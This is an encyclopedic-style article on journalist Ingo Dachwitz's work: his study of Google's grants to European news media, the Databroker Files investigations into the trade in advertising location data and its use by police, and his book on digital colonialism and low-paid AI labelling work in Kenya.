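# Ingo Dachwitz's reporting on AI Act lobbying, the data trade and the power of technology companies

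## Who Ingo Dachwitz is, and his study of Google's payments to the press

Ingo Dachwitz is a German journalist and communication scholar. He writes about data policy, online advertising and the political influence of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies (chiefly Alphabet's Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple). He earned a bachelor's degree in media management in 2011 and a master's in media and political communication in 2015. Since 2016 he has been an editor at netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital policy. He also co-hosts the podcast Off/On and has taught the political economy of digital media as a guest lecturer.

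Netzpolitik.org relies on donations, and its coverage openly favors digital rights, such as privacy and free expression online.

Two EU laws recur in his work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. Companies need a legal ground, such as consent, to process data about people, and those people can demand to see it or have it corrected or deleted. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to how risky a use or model is. It bans a few uses and puts its heavier requirements on systems in sensitive areas such as hiring.

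Big Tech companies are subject to both laws and lobby on both, and most people learn about that lobbying from the press. Whether the press can report freely on these companies therefore matters to the debate on AI rules, which Dachwitz joined later. He took up that question in 2020, before the data trade investigations that won him and his colleagues prizes.

### The quarrel over advertising money

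Dachwitz wrote the study in equal parts with Alexander Fanta, then the Brussels reporter of netzpolitik.org. It was published in German in October 2020 as *Medienmäzen Google* (2020), followed by an English edition, *Google, the media patron* (2020). According to the executive summary (2020), it was funded by the Otto Brenner foundation, which belongs to the metalworkers' union IG Metall, and the German trade union confederation DGB. In 2017, Fanta spent six months at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford and then some time at the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, both funded by Google. He discloses this in the introduction and says it prompted the research, because he wanted to know what Google gained from the funding.

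Publishers and Google have long fought over who earns money from news online. Newspapers used to earn money from both readers and advertisers. When advertising moved to the internet, most of it went to other companies. Fanta and Dachwitz cite an estimate that Google and Facebook together held more than three quarters of the German online advertising market in 2017. Publishers complained that Google used their headlines and text snippets without paying, and Google answered that it sent them readers for free.

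In 2009 German newspaper publishers began to demand an "ancillary copyright", a right to charge for even short extracts from news articles. Germany introduced one in 2013, but it brought in almost nothing. Google threatened to drop the publishers from its search results, and most of those in the collecting society VG Media let it use their extracts for free.

The French government had considered a tax on online advertising and then an ancillary copyright of its own, and Google had threatened to remove French sites from its results. In February 2013 President François Hollande and Google's Eric Schmidt instead signed an agreement that Google would put 60 million euros into a fund for digital projects at French publishers. The publishers had asked for 70 million in compensation. The fund eventually granted about 56 million.

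Two years later Google extended the model to the rest of Europe. The incoming EU digital commissioner, Günther Oettinger, had suggested an EU-wide copyright levy in October 2014. In April 2015 Google announced its Digital News Initiative, with 150 million euros for European media. The initiative's innovation fund had awarded about 141 million of that by 2019. Google puts the combined total of the two funds at 210 million euros. In 2018 it promised a further 300 million dollars worldwide.

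Fanta and Dachwitz think political pressure led Google to give the money. The dates fit, and Madhav Chinnappa, who ran the initiative for Google, conceded part of it. He told them the pressure had been "a bit of a wake-up call", but objected to drawing a direct causal link. If the money was meant to stop an ancillary copyright, it failed, because the EU adopted one anyway in its Copyright Directive.

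### Who got the money

For the analysis of grants, the two authors copied the European fund's project pages into a database. They analysed the 645 projects listed on Google's website, though Google counts 662 funded projects. The pages gave only a size class for each grant: up to 50,000 euros, up to 300,000 or up to a million. The two found exact sums for 295 projects by searching, emailing and telephoning, and used a typical figure for the class (40,000, 200,000 or 515,000 euros) for the other 350. Their total came to 140.4 million euros, against Google's 140.7 million. The close match suggests the estimates are reliable for the fund as a whole, but an estimate for a single publisher can be wrong by hundreds of thousands of euros.

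They also interviewed 25 people between January and March 2020. Fourteen were managers responsible for digital business at German media companies, including Axel Springer, *Der Spiegel*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and Zeit Online. The other eleven were digital journalists, whom the authors asked about their experience of covering Google. Fifteen of the 25 worked for organisations that had received grants. The authors had approached 30 managers, but more than half declined, usually because they did not want to comment publicly. The authors also sent a questionnaire on the use of Google products to 173 media companies and received 22 complete responses, which they do not treat as representative.

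Germany received more than any other country, 21.5 million euros for 92 projects. These were the six largest German recipients by the study's ranking, which rests on the most that each could have received under the size classes:

| Recipient | Grants | Sums disclosed (euros) | Possible total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WirtschaftsWoche* | 3 | 650,000 | 0.65–2.3 |
| Deutsche Welle | 4 | 437,500; 50,000; 25,000 | 0.65–2.1 |
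| *Handelsblatt* | 3 | none | 0.63–2.05 |
| Spiegel Online | 2 | 850,000; 689,116 | 0.6–2.0 (actual sum: 1.54) |
| DuMont | 2 | 475,000 | 0.6–2.0 |
| *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | 3 | 500,000 | 0.4–1.6 |

The order says little about who really received most. Spiegel Online comes fourth because two grants in the top size class could have brought it as much as two million euros. *Der Spiegel* was the only one of the ten largest recipients to disclose everything, and its actual total was 1.54 million. Put the authors' own typical figures in the gaps and *WirtschaftsWoche* comes to about 1.4 million euros and the other four to roughly a million each, so *Der Spiegel* probably received the most of any single title. By ownership the leader is the Holtzbrinck group DvH Medien, which has *Handelsblatt*, *WirtschaftsWoche* and the *Tagesspiegel* and received an estimated three million. (The study's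 conclusion gives "between 3 and 10 million euros" for each of three publishing groups. Its own chapter on the grants has much lower ranges, which add up to about that much for all three together.)

Across Europe, an estimated 73 percent of the money went to commercial media and 5 percent to non-profit media. Half of the recipient organisations were founded in 1996 or earlier. In Germany, regional publishers received four of the 28 grants above 300,000 euros. Fanta and Dachwitz infer from these figures that Google's funding reinforces the existing market and that "the rich get richer".

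That step is weaker than it looks, because Google does not name the applicants it rejected. The fund had 5,154 applications, and nobody outside can tell whether it preferred big publishers or whether they applied more often and with better proposals. The authors make a similar concession about the differences between countries, where they rule out deliberate steering by Google because outsiders held the majority on the jury that awarded the larger grants. But elsewhere they report that Google had to approve every final decision and could renew the jurors' terms. One juror, Miriam Meckel, was the publisher of *WirtschaftsWoche*.

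### Influence, self-censorship and dependence

None of the 25 interviewees reported that Google had tried to use its grants to influence coverage, and none of the journalists reported pressure from their own publishers to be less critical of the company. Several pointed to critical articles about Google that their outlets had published after receiving the grants.

Self-censorship is harder to assess. Four of the eleven journalists thought that closeness to Google could make reporting less critical. One of them imagined colleagues telling each other not to "go overboard" after such a generous grant. But these were worries about what might happen, mostly to other people. The journalists at funded organisations said that their own work was unaffected, and nobody described a story that an editor had softened or dropped. Two interviewees thought that a single project grant carries little risk,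 but that ongoing funding that jobs depend on carries more, which seems a sensible distinction.

Interviews are a poor way to detect self-censorship, because people who censor themselves may not notice it or may not admit it. A better test would compare how funded and unfunded papers covered Google before and after the grants. Fanta and Dachwitz did not attempt this, and they list changes in the coverage of Google among the subjects for further research. The heads of the DGB and the foundation acknowledge in their foreword to *Medienmäzen Google* that there can of course be no "proof" that Google's money limits anyone's independence. The study does document one conflict of interest at a smaller outlet, where journalists who reported on Google also ran the project that Google was paying for.

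There are two kinds of dependence on Google, and the evidence for each differs. The first is financial. Most managers at funded companies said they could not have carried out their projects without the grant. The authors write that innovation is impossible without Google, "at least based on the findings of this study", but their interviews do not support this. The digital manager of one major newspaper said such experiments needed no money from Google, and another manager described switching to projects that the company would have done anyway.

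The case is stronger for the second kind, which is technical. All 22 companies in the survey used Google products. Eighteen measured their audience with Google's tools and fifteen sold advertising through its systems. Seventeen had staff who worked often or mainly on making articles easier to find in search engines. One editor feared that journalists now wrote for an algorithm. But a manager at a large publisher remarked that Microsoft ran the company's entire office software and nobody asked whether Microsoft influenced its articles. The same company had dropped Google's audience-measuring tool after taking a grant, and Google had not complained. The comparison with Microsoft is limited, though, because a software supplier does not also compete with newspapers for advertising or decide how many readers find them.

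The study's evidence on lobbying is its strongest, because much of it comes from documents. In June 2018 the *Financial Times* reported on an email in which Chinnappa told the publishers in Google's working group that the planned EU copyright rules would "impede the free flow of information", and that anyone who felt strongly should contact their member of the European Parliament. Google also confirmed to Fanta and Dachwitz that it supported European Innovative Media Publishers, a group that campaigned against the ancillary copyright and whose listed members had almost all received grants. Commission papers that the two obtained through freedom-of-information requests record a meeting in February 2018 at which Google's representatives praised its partnership with publishers and opposed new regulation. Google thus used the network it had built with its grants to argue about laws that affected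 its own business, though none of this is improper in itself.

### Google's reply

Google cooperated with the study. Chinnappa and Ludovic Blecher, who had managed both funds, gave the authors an hour-long interview, and the German press spokesman, Ralf Bremer, answered questions in writing.

Asked whether the money was charity or business, Chinnappa said it was "somewhere in the middle". He said Google shared the news industry's values and also earned more when the news business did well. Bremer denied the media scholar Emily Bell's claim that the grants came from the marketing budget, but did not say which budget they came from. He stressed that recipients kept all rights to what they developed and did not have to use Google products. On the email about copyright, he said the publishers in the working group had asked for Google's position.

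The authors also asked the two managers about "infrastructural capture", the researcher Efrat Nechushtai's term for media that can no longer work without the resources of the companies they are supposed to watch. Chinnappa rejected the idea outright. He argued that good journalists would not be swayed by who supplied their advertising technology, and that journalism had dealt with such pressures from the beginning. Blecher compared the fund's internal barriers, which kept project details from Google's product and marketing staff, to the separation of newsroom and business side at a newspaper. Those barriers protected applicants from having their ideas taken, but they do not address the worry about self-censorship, which would arise inside the newsroom without Google doing anything.

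### From grants to licence fees

Google's payments to publishers changed in October 2020, when it launched News Showcase, a product in which publishers present selected articles and receive licence fees for them. Google promised a billion dollars over three years. Dachwitz and Fanta (2023) returned to the subject in *Presse und Plattformen*, a chapter in an academic collection on media ownership. They report from their own research that large German publishers received low six-figure sums a month and smaller ones five-figure sums. After a year, participants told them that the product had not noticeably increased their reach.

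A monthly fee is much closer to what the cautious interviewees of 2020 had warned about than a one-off grant for a football database is. Fanta and Dachwitz note in their executive summary that the contracts reportedly also let Google end the deal if a publisher joins a legal claim or complaint against it. They argue in the chapter that Google's support for journalism serves mainly to polish its image and fend off regulation. They write that more countries now legally require Google and similar companies to pay the media, but that the media still lack an independent way of dealing with Google's gifts and its hold on their infrastructure.

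The chapter's stated aim is to preserve and extend the autonomy of the media, and Fanta and Dachwitz had already set out in the study what this would require. Google should publish every grant in a database with the exact sum, and publishers should disclose both the money and their business dealings with the company. Newsrooms need new rules to replace the old separation between editors and the business side, which technology projects have weakened. Fanta and Dachwitz mention a code of conduct, or a promise by staff on funded projects not to report on the funder. Their most ambitious proposal is public money for innovation in the media, so that publishers have another source of funding, but they ask only that the German and European debate on this continue. They do not say who would hand out the grants, which is an awkward question in Germany because press law there, as they explain, exists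 largely to keep the state away from newspapers.

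## The investigations of the trade in advertising data

After the Google study, which covered the money in online advertising, Dachwitz investigated the data that the industry collects to target advertisements, and who else buys it. From 2024 he worked on these investigations mainly with Sebastian Meineck, a colleague at netzpolitik.org, and with reporters at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR).

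### From the app to the buyer

When a user allows a free, ad-funded weather app to read the phone's location, the location can leave the phone by two routes. The first is a ready-made software module from an advertising or tracking company, which many developers build into their apps. Scherschel explains in *Missing Link*, an article for the German technology site heise online, that the module collects the phone's location while the app is running and passes it on, and that the developer gets paid for this.

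The other route is real-time bidding, the auction of advertising space. Whenever the app has a space to fill, it sends details about the user to dozens or even hundreds of companies, which bid to show that person an advertisement. Every company receives the details, even though only one wins the auction, and some sell this data.

Each record carries an advertising ID, a number that Apple or Google assigns to a phone so that advertisers can recognise it across apps. Dachwitz showed an example in an online talk in July 2026, according to the *Bericht* (2026) of the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a privacy association. The record contained a date and time, the advertising ID, the operating system, and a longitude and latitude. A single record gives a phone's location at one moment, but the ID links all the records from that phone and so reveals its movements. Users can reset the ID, but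 Scherschel notes that some companies specialise in matching a person's old and new IDs.

Data brokers collect such records from many sources, bundle them and sell them, often by subscription. They find customers through online marketplaces such as Datarade in Berlin, which connects buyers with brokers and takes a commission without handling the data. By then the data is hard to trace, and app developers told the reporters that they often did not know who received their users' data.

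### How a number becomes a name

The records are better described as pseudonymised than as anonymous, the word brokers like to use. They contain a code instead of a name, and anyone who can combine the code with other facts may still be able to identify the person. The GDPR covers such data, although the European Commission has proposed to exempt some of it.

A phone usually spends the night at its owner's home and office hours at their workplace. *Targeting the EU*, an investigation that netzpolitik.org published with four partners in November 2025, begins with a phone that the team followed between a district of detached houses in Brussels and the Berlaymont building, the headquarters of the European Commission, about twenty minutes away by car. The locations were exact enough to pick out the office inside the building. Few people live in a detached house, so an address leads quickly to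 a name, through a doorbell sign, the telephone directory or a resident's website. The phone belonged to a top official in a unit under Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Its track also passed a spa and fitness centre on the way to work.

The reporters found the home addresses of five current or former EU employees in this way and contacted them. Two confirmed that the data showed their home, their workplace and their movements in Brussels. A Belgian journalist and a digital rights activist, whose phones were also in the data, confirmed their own data too. These are few checks, but one correct match is enough to refute the claim that the data are anonymous. The method probably works less well for people in large blocks of flats, where many residents share the same point on the map.

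### The Xandr file and the first Databroker Files

Dachwitz's reporting on the trade began with a list of what Xandr, a Microsoft-owned advertising company that ran a data marketplace, had on offer in 2021. netzpolitik.org reported on the list in 2023. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, it sorted an unknown number of people into more than 650,000 categories of personal characteristics. Dachwitz's talk about the list for the yearly congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hacker association, was titled "Die Akte Xandr" (the Xandr file), "a deep look into the abyss of the data industry", according to the CCC's *Speaker* page.

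A sales list is evidence of what sellers offered to advertisers, but it does not show how many people each category contained or whether they belonged there. In his 2026 talk, Dachwitz said the Xandr file concerned how advertisers sort and profile people within their own system, while the later project concerned what happens when the data leave that system.

That later work, the Databroker Files, began to appear in July 2024. *How data brokers sell our location data and jeopardise national security*, by Meineck and Dachwitz, describes a data set of 3.6 billion locations from Germany, collected over about two months at the end of 2023 and linked to around 11 million device IDs. The reporters had found the seller, the Datastream Group in Florida, through Datarade. The data set was a free sample for a subscription that cost about 14,000 dollars a month and promised locations from millions of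 phones worldwide, almost in real time. Scherschel writes that the journalists posed as interested buyers, but Dachwitz said in his talk that the companies that supplied the samples must have known who they were dealing with.

The team checked the data by identifying some of the people in them, including a senior official who handled security questions at a federal ministry and an employee of a German intelligence service. They also found that some IDs and timestamps were wrong. The true number of phones was probably below 11 million, since brokers sometimes attach invented IDs to real locations to make a data set look bigger.

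Neither Datarade nor Datastream answered the reporters. Datarade had told a Dutch radio station earlier that year that it was only an intermediary and allowed only legal content. Its claim to be only an intermediary may be legally strong, because Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded after a preliminary review that the GDPR probably did not apply to it. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, who was about to become federal commissioner, called this a "legal protection gap" and asked parliament to close it.

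Germany's Defence Ministry thought it very likely that every member of the armed forces faced this risk, at work and in private. The Consumer Protection Ministry called for advertising that needs no personal data. According to Netzpolitik.org's archive of the series, *Databroker Files*, a largely state-financed fund owned shares in Datarade, and members of the Bundestag from four parties demanded consequences. In November 2024, the team and the US magazine *WIRED* reported that the same kind of data exposed the most important American and NATO bases in Germany.

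### Apps, a Lithuanian firm and Brussels

The 2024 data did not show which apps the locations came from, but another free sample, from a US broker, did. In January 2025 netzpolitik.org, BR and partners in several other countries, including *Le Monde*, reported on 380 million locations from 137 countries, linked to around 40,000 apps. The locations were very precise for only some of these apps. An app's presence in the data also does not prove that its developer sold anything, since the details may have leaked through an ad auction.

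The team worked out the exact address of one woman in Lower Bavaria by comparing the sample with other data sets. Basic Thinking (2025), a German technology blog, recounts that she lived in a single-family house and had visited a specialist clinic nearby, which allowed guesses about her health. She confirmed the data and said she used the app of WetterOnline, Germany's most popular weather service. Another track led to a user of the gay dating app Grindr in Norway who, in the words of the reporters, under no circumstances wanted anyone to find him.

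As a result of the reporting on WetterOnline, the responsible data protection authority confirmed that the company had shared precise locations without valid consent, and the company tightened its rules. When a member of the team asked what data the company held about them, they received an answer only after a complaint and many months, and found it incomplete. A regulator later found that a popular German dating app had sent exact locations to advertising companies even when users had refused consent.

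The reporters also looked for the companies in the middle of the chain. One was Eskimi, a marketing firm based in Lithuania and so directly subject to EU law. It reportedly supplied a US broker with the locations of phones in Germany, which Eskimi denies. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU*, netzpolitik.org's late-2025 summary of the project, still includes both the allegation and the denial. Dachwitz and his colleagues described other connections between Eskimi and the trade in sensitive data, but those do not establish whether it sold these particular records.

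In November 2025 came the investigation that exposed the official in the Berlaymont. The team, now with *L'Echo* in Belgium, *Le Monde* and the Dutch broadcaster BNR, analysed two free samples with 278 million locations in Belgium from a few weeks in 2024 and 2025. These were the counts at three sites:

| Site in Brussels | Locations | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission (Berlaymont) | about 2,000 | 264 |
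| European Parliament | about 5,800 | 756 |
| NATO headquarters | 9,600 | 543 |

The counts include everyone who carried a phone into the building, so some of the devices may have belonged to visitors.

NATO replied that it knew of the general risk and had taken measures, which it would not describe. Its representative also urged the reporters not to link any phone at the headquarters to a named person. The Belgian military was working on a directive advising personnel against apps that could reveal where they live or work.

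The Commission said it was "concerned". It gave its staff new guidance on the tracking settings of their work and private phones, and warned other EU bodies and the national computer security teams. An internal email advised employees to switch off personalised advertising. But the Commission saw no need for a new law. Its spokesman said the GDPR was already strong legislation and national authorities had to enforce it.

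### The police as customers

German agencies had warned their staff about foreign spies who buy such data. When Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the Bundestag for the Left Party, asked about purchases by Germany's own security authorities, the federal government refused to answer, even in a form that members could read confidentially. It said that disclosure might lead suspects to change their behaviour and foreign states to tamper with the data. It did not rule out that a purchase could be appropriate in individual cases.

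Dachwitz and Meineck (2025), in *Bundesregierung macht Datenkauf zum Staatsgeheimnis*, published this answer together with a legal opinion that the Bundestag's research service completed in November 2025. According to the opinion, the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) have no legal power to make such purchases, and it is unclear whether the intelligence services do. The government's best argument is that advertising databases are "publicly accessible sources", which officials may consult like anyone else. Heise online's *Data trading under the radar* reports that Specht-Riemenschneider, by then federal commissioner, replied that the law protects even public data and that a bulk purchase always includes people who have nothing to do with the case. Calling these databases public is also odd because access costs thousands of euros a month and the people in them do not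 know that they are there.

The first confirmation of use by German police came in June 2026. Netzpolitik.org and BR sent freedom-of-information and press requests to the criminal police offices of all 16 states, using a list of companies that sell advertising data for surveillance, a business known in the industry as advertising-based intelligence, or ADINT. The list came from the tracking researcher Wolfie Christl and the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Dachwitz and Meineck (2026) report in *Deutsche Polizei nutzt offenbar rechtswidrig Databroker* that two states said they had used data from commercial sellers, five clearly said they had not, and nine refused to answer.

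Of the two state offices, only Mecklenburg-Vorpommern confirmed that its data included phone locations from the advertising industry. Brandenburg first declined to specify, then said that it had bought no personal location data and had used sources such as credit agencies, as Meineck (2026) reports in *Die Woche, als wir die Databroker-Debatte in die Bundesländer holten*. Heise online's *Advertising tracking* opens by stating that two state offices admitted to buying location data, but Brandenburg made no such admission. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern said that it had used the data on a small scale, for cybercrime and economic crime, and would not do so again. It did not disclose whether it had bought the data itself or used a service provider, and the reporters do not know whether any tax money was spent.

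The legal objection is that police usually need a court order to locate a phone through the mobile network, and that buying the data lets them avoid this requirement. None of the 16 state data protection authorities could name a specific legal basis for the practice. Mark Zöller, a professor of police law in Munich, considers it unlawful. The data protection commissioner of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern opened an audit of the state's criminal police.

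Meineck (2026) reports in *Opposition fordert Aufklärung in acht Bundesländern* that opposition politicians in eight states demanded answers. They learned little. In response to the inquiry *Nutzung kommerzieller Standortdaten und Databroker-Dienste durch Berliner Sicherheitsbehörden* (Schrader, 2026), the Berlin government said that its police use open sources only within the law, and kept the rest secret. Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry refused to answer nine of the ten questions in *Verwendung von kommerziell erhobenen Daten durch die baden-württembergischen Polizeibehörden* (Weirauch, 2026). It answered the tenth by saying that its police had never consulted the state's data protection commissioner on the subject. Both governments argued that an answer would help criminals adapt. But five states had said no and a sixth had said yes, so some police forces evidently did not think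 an answer would do much harm.

Two further reports followed in the autumn. In *Sicherheitsbehörden lassen sich mit Werbedaten ausspionieren*, Dachwitz (2026) described how journalists in Austria had used brokers' data to trace sensitive movement profiles, and how the country's security authorities used such data too. In November, Bloomberg named the "German Federal Police" among the users of Webloc, a program from the US company Penlink. Webloc can reconstruct where a phone has been over the past twelve months, with hourly updates. Bloomberg relied on company documents and seven anonymous current and former employees. For *Bundespolizei soll Online-Werbung für Überwachung nutzen*, Dachwitz and Meineck (2026) asked the Federal Police and the BKA about the claim but received no reply. The Interior Ministry would neither confirm nor deny it.

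### The Norwegian ruling against Xandr

In October 2026 Norway fined Xandr, a Microsoft subsidiary and the company in the 2023 file, over data from Grindr. The case arose from a complaint that the Norwegian Consumer Council made in January 2020 with the help of the Austrian privacy group noyb, not from Dachwitz's reporting. The conduct Xandr was fined for ended in April 2020, two years before Microsoft bought the company.

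The ruling concerns the auction of advertising space. According to *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), a summary by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection authorities, Xandr had processed at least the fact that a person used Grindr, their advertising ID and their IP address. The regulator counted the use of Grindr as information about sexual orientation, which companies generally need explicit consent to process under the GDPR. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid.

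Xandr argued that it only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for consent. The regulator answered that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, and that each company in the chain must check consent itself. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, found in the full text of the decision that Xandr had also deleted records while it knew of the investigation. The regulator fined Xandr 92 million kroner, which is about 8.5 million euros according to the decision and 8.6 million according to the regulator's press release. Xandr had three weeks to appeal.

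### Consent, free services and a ban

Dachwitz thinks that consent has failed as a safeguard. In his 2026 talk he argued that people do not give it freely or know the consequences, and that data collected for one purpose are then sold for any purpose. The rights to see and delete one's data help little against companies one has never heard of. He also criticised regulators for focusing on individual complaints and cookie banners while neglecting the market behind them. He recommended deleting the advertising ID and withdrawing location permissions, but does not expect this to solve the problem.

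His political demands were to fix the rules on consent, monitor advertising technology companies more closely, keep pseudonymised data under the GDPR, and tighten the rules on the authorities' use of data. He also wanted to curb personalised advertising and the data trade as a matter of principle. As the association reports them, his demands are softer than the complete ban on tracking for advertising that the Chaos Computer Club and the Federation of German Consumer Organisations want. A ban would stop the data at the source, before anyone has to work out who resold it.

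Brokers and app companies reply that users agreed. This is a serious argument, because the GDPR leaves the decision to the individual, and a ban would take it away from people who would rather accept tracking than pay for an app. Consent might be a fair basis for advertising in a weather app, but it is hard to interpret that consent as agreement to resale by a broker in Florida, let alone to a search by the police.

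The industry also argues that nobody could finance free media and platforms without personalised advertising and the trade in data. European publishers made this argument when they joined Silicon Valley companies, their opponents in the copyright dispute, to fight the ePrivacy Regulation. The European Parliament's version would have let people refuse tracking through a single, binding setting in their browser or phone. The companies warned of the end of free journalism online, and in spring 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal after years of deadlock. The usual counter-proposal is contextual advertising, which matches advertisements to the content of a page instead of to a profile of the reader. Publishers who doubt that it would bring in enough money have a legitimate concern. That concern does not extend to data brokers, though, because an app can show advertisements without anyone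 selling data on its users' movements.

Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, wants a ban on trading particularly sensitive location data for other purposes, a register of brokers and consistent enforcement. He considers a complete ban a "far-reaching step" that needs careful thought. The Commission relies on enforcement alone. WetterOnline changed its practices within months of the first reports, which supports that approach. But WetterOnline is a single app with a well-known name and an office in Germany, and the Xandr case took nearly seven years.

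The reporting brought the subject to a wider public. *Databroker Files* (Meineck, 2024) lists a Grimme Online Award and the Datenschutz Medienpreis, a German prize for journalism on data protection, both for 2024. *Under Surveillance* (European Press Prize, 2025) records the Innovation Award for the work with BR. According to the account of his talk, netzpolitik.org deliberately put soldiers, spies and officials at the centre of its stories to increase their impact. That choice probably helped win over conservatives such as Voss. It may also have made it easier for the Commission to respond with advice to its own staff.

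## The book Digitaler Kolonialismus

The location data investigations mostly concerned people in Europe, who can at least invoke the GDPR. *Digitaler Kolonialismus*, published by C.H. Beck in February 2025, deals with people who have much less protection, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Dachwitz wrote it with Sven Hilbig, a legal scholar who works on trade and digital policy at the Protestant aid organisation Brot für die Welt (Bread for the World). They argue that digitalisation, which its promoters like to call a revolution, has largely prolonged a power structure that is more than 500 years old.

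### What the authors mean by digital colonialism

Dachwitz and Hilbig use the term "digital colonialism" for the ways technology companies and powerful states gain advantages at the expense of people, states and nature in the Global South. They build on Kwame Nkrumah, the first president of Ghana, who described "neo-colonialism" in a 1966 book. Nkrumah argued that the new African states were formally sovereign but had little freedom to act. Their economies still served Europe, which bought their raw materials and sold them manufactured goods. Dachwitz and Hilbig think that this inherited order helped the technology companies become dominant, and that the companies and the governments behind them now maintain it.

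Digitaler Kolonialismus acknowledges that the methods of colonialism have changed. Technology companies conquer digital space instead of land, profit from surveillance instead of violence, and employ low-paid workers instead of slaves. But they still exploit people and nature without caring what happens locally, and they still justify this with a promise of progress. Colonial powers claimed to bring civilisation, while companies and governments now promise that AI and internet access will let poor countries catch up with rich ones or even overtake them.

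The authors acknowledge that the idea comes from the Global South and credit, among others, the Guatemalan human rights lawyer Renata Ávila Pinto, who wrote the afterword. They also describe themselves as two white men from central Europe and admit that their focus on powerful companies leaves little room for digital success stories from the South. That is a real gap, because the book can show that digitalisation has victims in Kenya but not whether Kenyans have lost more from it than they have gained.

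The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the earlier and better-known idea of "data colonialism". Couldry was already lecturing on it in Berlin in 2018, when he discussed it with Bächle in *Are we colonised by data?* (Bächle and Couldry, 2018). Couldry and Mejias hold that companies now appropriate the lives of people everywhere by turning them into data, much as colonial powers appropriated land. Dachwitz and Hilbig object to analyses that treat data collection as exploitation that affects everyone equally. They say this use of "colonialism" is metaphorical and hides the North's material exploitation of the South.

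They name nobody in that passage, and the charge would not quite fit Couldry and Mejias, who mean "colonialism" literally and also write about global inequality. The smaller difference is that Couldry and Mejias see a new form of colonialism with a new resource, while Dachwitz, in a talk to the European branch of WACC, a Christian communication network, called digital colonialism the continuation of an existing order. WACC's *The hidden cost of AI* is an account of that talk.

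### The workers behind AI

The book's first chapter opens in Nairobi, at an office of the US outsourcing company Sama, whose clients have included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A former employee whom the authors call William marked trees and road signs in street pictures for self-driving cars before he led a team there that labelled texts for OpenAI. A chatbot learns from huge amounts of text, some of it vile, so people have to read examples and mark what is wrong with them to teach it what not to write. William's team read descriptions of sexual violence, including against children, and another team read about torture and executions.

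Sama paid the workers on the ChatGPT job between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour, according to a *Time* investigation cited in African Arguments' *The invisible labour of Africa in the Digital Revolution*. In his talk, Dachwitz cited an International Labour Organization study that found AI platform workers in Kenya earned 89 cents an hour on average. Three quarters of them had a degree or were studying for one. William described the psychological support as a group session in which a counsellor asked thirty people how work was going.

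Nathan Nkunzimana, from Burundi, moderated posts on Facebook and Instagram for the same company. He had lost his job in the pandemic and was happy to find one with a well-known technology firm. Nobody explained what the work involved, and he had to sign an agreement that forbade him to talk about it even to his wife. When he finished training and started on live posts, he heard colleagues screaming. He stayed for two years and told the authors that for a time he lost his faith in humanity.

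These accounts are detailed, and other evidence supports them. In Kenya, 184 content moderators have sued Meta, Sama and others over their working conditions. The total number of such workers is much less certain. Dachwitz and Hilbig cite a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million people working behind the scenes of the digital world, but that estimate covers online gig work in general, including freelance designers and programmers. The number of people who label data or moderate content is probably far smaller.

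*Digitaler Kolonialismus* also describes what these people do once a system is running. It uses a scheme by the researchers Marion Coville, Antonio Casilli and Paola Tubaro, in which humans prepare the data, check the results and sometimes do the supposedly automatic work themselves. These roles can blur, as in Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers took what they wanted and left, and cameras and sensors were supposed to work out the bill. The US outlet The Information reported that people had to check 70 percent of purchases in 2022, against a target of 5 percent, and that Amazon used more than 1,000 workers in India for this. Amazon did not dispute these numbers when netzpolitik.org asked. It said it was dropping the system because customers wanted to see their receipts.

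### "AI will fix this"

The first chapter takes its motto from Mark Zuckerberg. When US senators questioned him in 2018 about hate speech and disinformation on Facebook, he mentioned AI more than thirty times and promised that it would deal with such problems within five to ten years. Seven years later, Dachwitz and Hilbig write, "AI did not fix it." The publisher turned this into a forecast, "AI will not fix it", in its blurb for *Digitaler Kolonialismus*, which appears in the bookseller jpc's listing.

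They argue that whether a post is acceptable often depends on context, such as irony or quotation, which machines have trouble detecting. As evidence, they point out that Meta employs about 15,000 moderators, more than ever. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Facebook has grown from a billion users in 2012 to more than three billion now, so the number of moderators could rise even while software did a growing share of the work. Zuckerberg's ten years also don't end until 2028.

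The authors are sceptical of the term "artificial intelligence". They quote the researcher Kate Crawford, who says that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, and they adopt the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string plausible words together without processing their meaning. Many researchers disputed that description when the book appeared, and it fits the much more capable models of 2026 even less well. But the argument about labour does not depend on it, because even a very intelligent model can behave well as a result of work done by people in Nairobi for two dollars an hour.

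Dachwitz and Hilbig argue that talk of AI as an independent actor helps developers, sellers and users avoid blame for what their programs do. It also hides the workers, which makes it hard for them to demand better pay. Better technology would not change this by itself, since the companies that own it decide who gets the gains.

### Data and minerals

The authors describe an international division of labour in which companies collect data all over the world, store them in the North, have people in the South prepare them, and keep the profit. Burghard's term paper at Paderborn University, *Der koloniale Bumerang im digitalen Kolonialismus*, collects the book's figures on how few companies dominate these markets. Google and Apple supply 99 percent of mobile operating systems, and Google and Microsoft handle 91 percent of web searches.

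The authors concede that Europe is also a "data mine" for Big Tech. But the EU can at least try to restrain the companies with the GDPR and its platform laws, while many poorer states have neither the economic weight nor the institutions to do so. One of the book's cases is Cambridge Analytica, which became notorious for using Facebook profiles in the 2016 US election. It and its parent company had already tried out their methods in Trinidad and Tobago in 2010, Kenya in 2013 and Nigeria in 2015.

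They extend the argument to farming, where they see a "rich harvest" for technology and agricultural companies. The example matters to them because it shows that data extraction reaches beyond the digital world into food production.

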